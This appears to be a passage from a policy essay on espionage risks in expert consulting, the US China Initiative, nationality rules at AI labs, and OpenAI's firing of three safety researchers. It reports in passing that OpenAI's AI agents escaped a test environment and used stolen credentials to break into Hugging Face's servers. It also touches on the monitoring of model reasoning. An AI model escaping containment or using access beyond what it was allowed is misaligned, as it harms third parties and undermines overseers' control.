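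The rule also doesn't stop a client from building a relationship with the expert. Schultz's first paid paper was harmless too. An expert who sticks to published sources in the first report has to keep doing so in the fourth, when the client is friendly, the money is useful and the question is only slightly more specific. The rule doesn't protect against a malicious file either, because a hacker who wants access to a laptop doesn't care how good the answers are.

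### Reporting to a security office

The Five Eyes agencies tell people who think they have been targeted to contact their organisation's security office. This is useful even if the person isn't sure, because the office can compare reports. If three employees each report a slightly odd question from the same small consultancy, and each question is about a different part of one project, the office can see a pattern that none of them could see alone.

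The phishing trials support reporting more than they support training. Rozema and Davis found that in 36 to 55 per cent of the combinations of fake email and training group, somebody reported the email before anyone clicked. Lain and colleagues found that employees' reports quickly revealed new phishing campaigns, created a manageable workload and continued over long periods. A few alert people can protect the rest. If ten employees receive the same approach and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of reporting it, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one will.

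Reporting depends on somebody being suspicious, so it misses an approach that seems normal to everyone. A collector who sends each target a different message under a different company name makes the reports harder to connect, and AI has made it easier to write those messages. The collector may also approach only one person.

Many likely targets, such as freelancers, retired officials and people who have just lost their jobs, have no security office to report to. They answer the advertisements that the Five Eyes bulletin describes, and in Canada they can telephone CSIS directly. Employees who are looking for another job may not want their employer to know that they were talking to a recruiter. A security office that wants their reports would have to promise not to tell managers about those conversations, and staff would have to believe it. Steptoe recommends that companies set up clear internal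 channels for such reports and watch for unusual offers of paid consulting.

A genuine consultancy with a hidden client could still pass all of these checks. Its recruiter is who she says she is, it names a real and plausible client, and its questions at first concern only published material, so the expert has nothing to report. The collector gets a competent summary and a relationship with an expert who has accepted payment. An employer that requires staff to clear paid outside work in advance would at least have a list of the firms involved, and might notice that the same small consultancy had hired five of its engineers.

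## What suspicion costs honest researchers and safety work

Outreach that shows one warning sign is probably still honest, so anyone who treats that sign as proof will mostly turn away honest people. Refusing a consulting call does little harm to either side. Suspicion does far more harm when prosecutors act on weak signs, or when staff at an AI lab stop talking to the people who check the lab's work.

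### The China Initiative

The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to counter hacking, economic espionage and trade secret theft. The Diplomat (2021) quotes one of the initiative's main goals, a strategy for "non-traditional collectors" such as researchers in laboratories and universities.

Few of the resulting cases alleged spying. In a count cited by The Diplomat, former federal prosecutor Peter Toren found 61 cases charged by January 2021, five of which alleged economic espionage. Most of the defendants faced charges such as wire fraud or making false statements. US law defines economic espionage as stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government, so the five cases probably leave out some people who stole technology for a company or for themselves.

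Law360's *'Overheated'* reports that prosecutors indicted nearly two dozen academics, the vast majority for errors on government paperwork or alleged false statements to investigators. More of the Justice Department's China Initiative cases ended in dismissals than in convictions. In a typical case, a professor had applied for a federal grant without mentioning a post or funding at a Chinese university. Former Justice Department officials told CBS News that they wanted to deter academics from hiding ties that China could exploit (*Justice Department drops China spy initiative as past target speaks out*).

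Asking about hidden ties is reasonable, but prosecutors treated them as the offence they feared rather than as a warning sign. Honest people also left things off the forms. Peter Zeidenberg, a lawyer for around a dozen researchers under investigation, said some people lied because they were afraid.

The academic cases began to collapse in 2021. Prosecutors dropped five cases against Chinese researchers over two days in July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump’s anti-spy ‘China Initiative’ is unraveling* (2021). Law360 found that litigation documents showed dissent within the FBI and internal doubts about whether the scientists had broken the law. In September a judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineering professor in Tennessee whom prosecutors had accused of hiding a joint appointment in China to get NASA funding.

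Agents handcuffed and jailed Gang Chen, a US citizen and professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who faced up to 20 years in prison. A judge dismissed all the charges in January 2022, after prosecutors concluded they could not prove them. The Justice Department ended its China Initiative the next month.

The initiative also caught people who had stolen technology. Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022) notes several guilty verdicts, some in clear cases of economic espionage. Yeo's guilty plea and Xu's conviction date from the same years. In those two cases, prosecutors could point to what the defendants had asked for and whom they had paid, whereas most of the academic cases rested on an undeclared relationship.

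*DOJ scraps the China Initiative* (The China Project, 2022) cites an MIT Technology Review analysis which found that nearly 90 per cent of the people charged under the initiative were of Chinese heritage. Together with the dismissals, this suggests that investigators gave too much weight to a person's background and contacts. The figure alone doesn't prove discrimination, because the programme was about China and Chinese intelligence services do seek out people with family there.

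The harm to researchers who never faced charges is harder to measure. Thomas (2022) reported for the American Institute of Physics that surveys suggested widespread anxiety among researchers. Advocates quoted in WORLD's *Aiming at China, hitting scientists* said academics and young people were being discouraged from becoming citizens or applying for federal grants. But advocates mostly hear from people with complaints, and anxious researchers may still apply for grants. Comparing applications and departures before and after 2018, with colleagues of other backgrounds as a control, would provide much better evidence than surveys or advocates' accounts.

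Fear could also make real approaches harder to detect. A professor who receives an odd invitation from a Chinese university can help investigators by reporting it. But if she has watched colleagues go to court over their Chinese contacts, she may delete the message and tell nobody.

### Letters to nine AI companies

The same argument now extends to AI. On 29 April 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley wrote to Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and xAI, asking for written answers to nine questions by 26 May. *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reproduces the letter.

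The senators cited the conviction of Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, and an April 2025 report that China's Ministry of State Security targets ethnic Chinese people as a matter of policy. According to the report, the Chinese authorities also intimidate Chinese citizens and ethnic Chinese people abroad who work on frontier AI. People with family or money in China are especially easy to pressure. The senators added that stealing model weights is more like taking a finished product than a blueprint.

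Those are serious reasons to ask how a lab protects its weights and staff. Most of the senators' questions are about that, including how the company vets people in sensitive roles, how many people can reach the weights, and whether it would tell the government about a theft. In two questions about nationality, the senators asked how many Chinese nationals each company employs, how many of them have access to the weights, and which roles, if any, are closed to them.

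A headcount of Chinese nationals doesn't measure the threat described in the letter. American citizens can face pressure through relatives in China, but the count leaves them out, while it includes many Chinese nationals who have no access to anything a foreign service wants. It also doesn't show who might be tempted by money, which motivated Schultz, Mallory and the three Americans who wrote for Yeo. The count would miss the engineer accused of hiding a recorder at OpenAI, who is Saudi.

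Nationality could still carry some information. Suppose that one employee in 5,000 secretly works for a foreign service, and that Chinese nationals are ten times as likely to do so, or one in 500. A lab that excluded all Chinese nationals would then lose 499 honest colleagues for each spy it kept out. That might be worth it for the handful of people who guard the weights, but the same rule would do a lot of damage to a whole research department.

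Closer monitoring of access would cover everyone, including an American whose debts make them vulnerable to recruitment. If a lab is worried about pressure on employees' relatives, it could also offer confidential help, which employees are more likely to accept if the lab doesn't already regard them as suspects.

The US government has already applied a broader nationality rule to AI. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including access by foreign employees inside the United States, according to the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). The letter criticizes the administration's process and transparency and questions the order's strategic effect. The order would have cut off a Canadian working on the models' safety in California but not an American contractor paid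 by a foreign intelligence service.

### Why safety work needs outsiders

A lab can miss faults in its own models, and commercial pressure gives it reasons not to look closely. OpenAI argues in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments help validate safety claims and protect against blind spots.

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August.

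Press reports revealed that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months earlier that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from 20 House Democrats that cites The New York Times for this. According to the letter, the executives justified the quick pace of testing by pointing to the release schedule, and OpenAI left the warnings out of an August reply to Congress.

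Almost everyone who does this kind of work has to ask for non-public information. An evaluator wants to know which failures a lab's monitors missed, and the answer would also help someone trying to evade them. A reporter who asks an engineer whether the company is cutting its tests short could be a collector trying to learn the launch date. An academic collaborator may ask about failed experiments to avoid repeating them, and a competitor would want the same information.

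Safety discussions between Chinese and Western researchers are especially vulnerable to suspicion. If a Beijing academic asks how an American lab checks whether its models hide their intentions, the answer might help make Chinese models safer, but an intelligence officer could ask the same question. The Chinese academic is also taking a risk, since Chinese authorities have accused consultancies of helping foreigners buy sensitive information. If both sides discuss only what they have already published, they gain little beyond what they could learn from each other's papers.

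### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI and three of its former safety researchers disagreed publicly about whether conversations with safety organizations were leaks or part of the job. The case isn't about foreign intelligence, but it matters here because it concerns where legitimate contact ends.

The dismissals became public on 1 October. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's Hugging Face investigation, in which Mikita Balesni also took part. Jasmine Wang worked on safety cases, which are arguments that a model is safe enough to train or use. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It described a pattern of violations without specifying them or linking them to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

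The researchers answered in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave an explanation for each person:

- Korbak dealt with METR while OpenAI was still writing its policies for an unprecedented investigation, and he tried to follow them as they stood. He said separately that OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
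- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning that people can still read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble. He says he kept his managers informed, discussed the work with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing material.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She asked for its removal when she no longer needed it, but the IT department didn't act. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

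All three deny leaking to The Information, which had published an article about possible problems in monitoring OpenAI's Astra models. They say the article undermined their own work.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described, according to The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (2026). The company said it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

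Constantin adds that OpenAI reportedly fired the three after checking their personal phones and finding disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety organization Redwood Research. Many people in security and journalism use that setting routinely, so it is weak evidence of wrongdoing. But it also means nobody can check what the chats contained, which hurts the researchers as much as the company. The three say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI.

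The researchers' account is much more detailed, but their reputations are at stake and they can only answer the accusations they know about. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing the information it wants to protect. Since it has released none, outsiders can't tell who is right.

OpenAI and the three disagree most sharply about the rules. OpenAI says the three broke "clear policies". The three say that norms shifted, and they ask the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organizations "so that no one has to guess". Both sides could be partly right if the written policy was clear but managers had long tolerated looser practice.

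The House Democrats called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and asked OpenAI what they had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. Whistleblower is an awkward label for Korbak, who says he was doing assigned work. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* bans retaliation, gives staff an anonymous phone line and recognizes their right to report to government agencies. These protections are more useful to an employee with a complaint than to one who talks to an evaluator every day and is unsure which remarks could get him fired.

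According to the letter, the firings have made former colleagues afraid to speak. The people who wrote it can't measure that from outside, but the fear would be understandable, and it would hurt security as well as safety. An engineer who realizes that he told a "consultant" too much should report it the same day. He is less likely to do so if he has just seen a colleague fired over outside conversations.

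### Rules that don't require guessing

Labs need rules that let evaluators in and keep collectors out without asking each engineer to judge a stranger's motives. The options differ mainly in what they make the engineer check:

| What the rule checks | A collector posing as an American consultant | An honest Chinese safety researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Gets through | Gets no answer |
| Whether the lab has approved the contact | Gets no answer, unless an approved organization employs them | Gets through if the lab has approved them |
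| Whether the topic is on an agreed list | Gets answers on that topic | Gets answers on that topic |
| How sensitive the information is | Gets only what the lab would tell anyone | Gets only what the lab would tell anyone |

In November 2026, OpenAI set up the most developed example of named channels when it agreed to let staff from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI models, work inside the company as assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms. OpenAI screens each person for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, and provides devices and a workspace on site. For six weeks, Transluce's staff can examine selected models, internal evaluations and records. They can ask for anything else they want, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI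 refused.

An arranged channel for outside assessors removes most of the guesswork. An engineer who gets a question through it knows who is asking and that the company has agreed to the work. A stranger claiming to be from Transluce would have to explain why they weren't using it.

Apollo's agreement also covers casual conversation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a condition that Apollo can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Engineers can therefore speak more freely, because Apollo can't publish something on the strength of a careless remark alone. The assessor has still heard the remark, though, and would be a good target for anyone trying to elicit it.

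The drawback is that OpenAI chooses its own examiners and controls much of what they see. It can request redactions of non-public information from Transluce's report, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full findings do go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to give evaluators access like an employee's, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. Many safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of the promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees but still thinks the pilot is worth having.

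Named channels also leave out everyone the lab hasn't approved, including most academics and every journalist. For them, a lab can publish a list of topics that staff may discuss with anybody, which might include published methods, the general design of safeguards and the researcher's opinions about the field. If the Beijing academic asked an engineer at a conference about testing for hidden intentions, the engineer could then explain the published method but decline to say which unreleased model failed the test. The engineer would give the same answers to an American consultant offering $300 an hour.

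Like a rule of answering only from published material, such a list works regardless of who is asking but fails when an engineer misjudges what is public. It also avoids insulting honest foreigners. The list has to be broad enough to allow useful collaboration and narrow enough to protect sensitive work. Somebody has to keep it up to date, and ideally staff can ask someone who answers within a day or so. If approval takes a month, people will probably stop asking.

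Rules against sharing non-public information have a more serious flaw when the secret is itself the safety problem. The warning that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly was non-public and probably useful to an attacker, so a strict rule would have kept it inside the company whose executives had set it aside. Staff need a protected way to report such problems to a regulator or an independent board committee that can hear the details without publishing them. In an undated comparison, AIWI, a group that presses AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, called OpenAI's the most comprehensive from a frontier lab. It noted that Anthropic had also published one and that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not.

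A sensible arrangement would combine these rules, basing what staff may tell a stranger on how sensitive the information is and using approved channels to tell particular people more for a stated purpose. Considering nationality as well would add little, except perhaps for a few posts with direct access to model weights, where a lab would want to vet everyone closely anyway. If OpenAI had written down which details Korbak could share with METR, and on which app, their dispute would at least have been about the same written rules.
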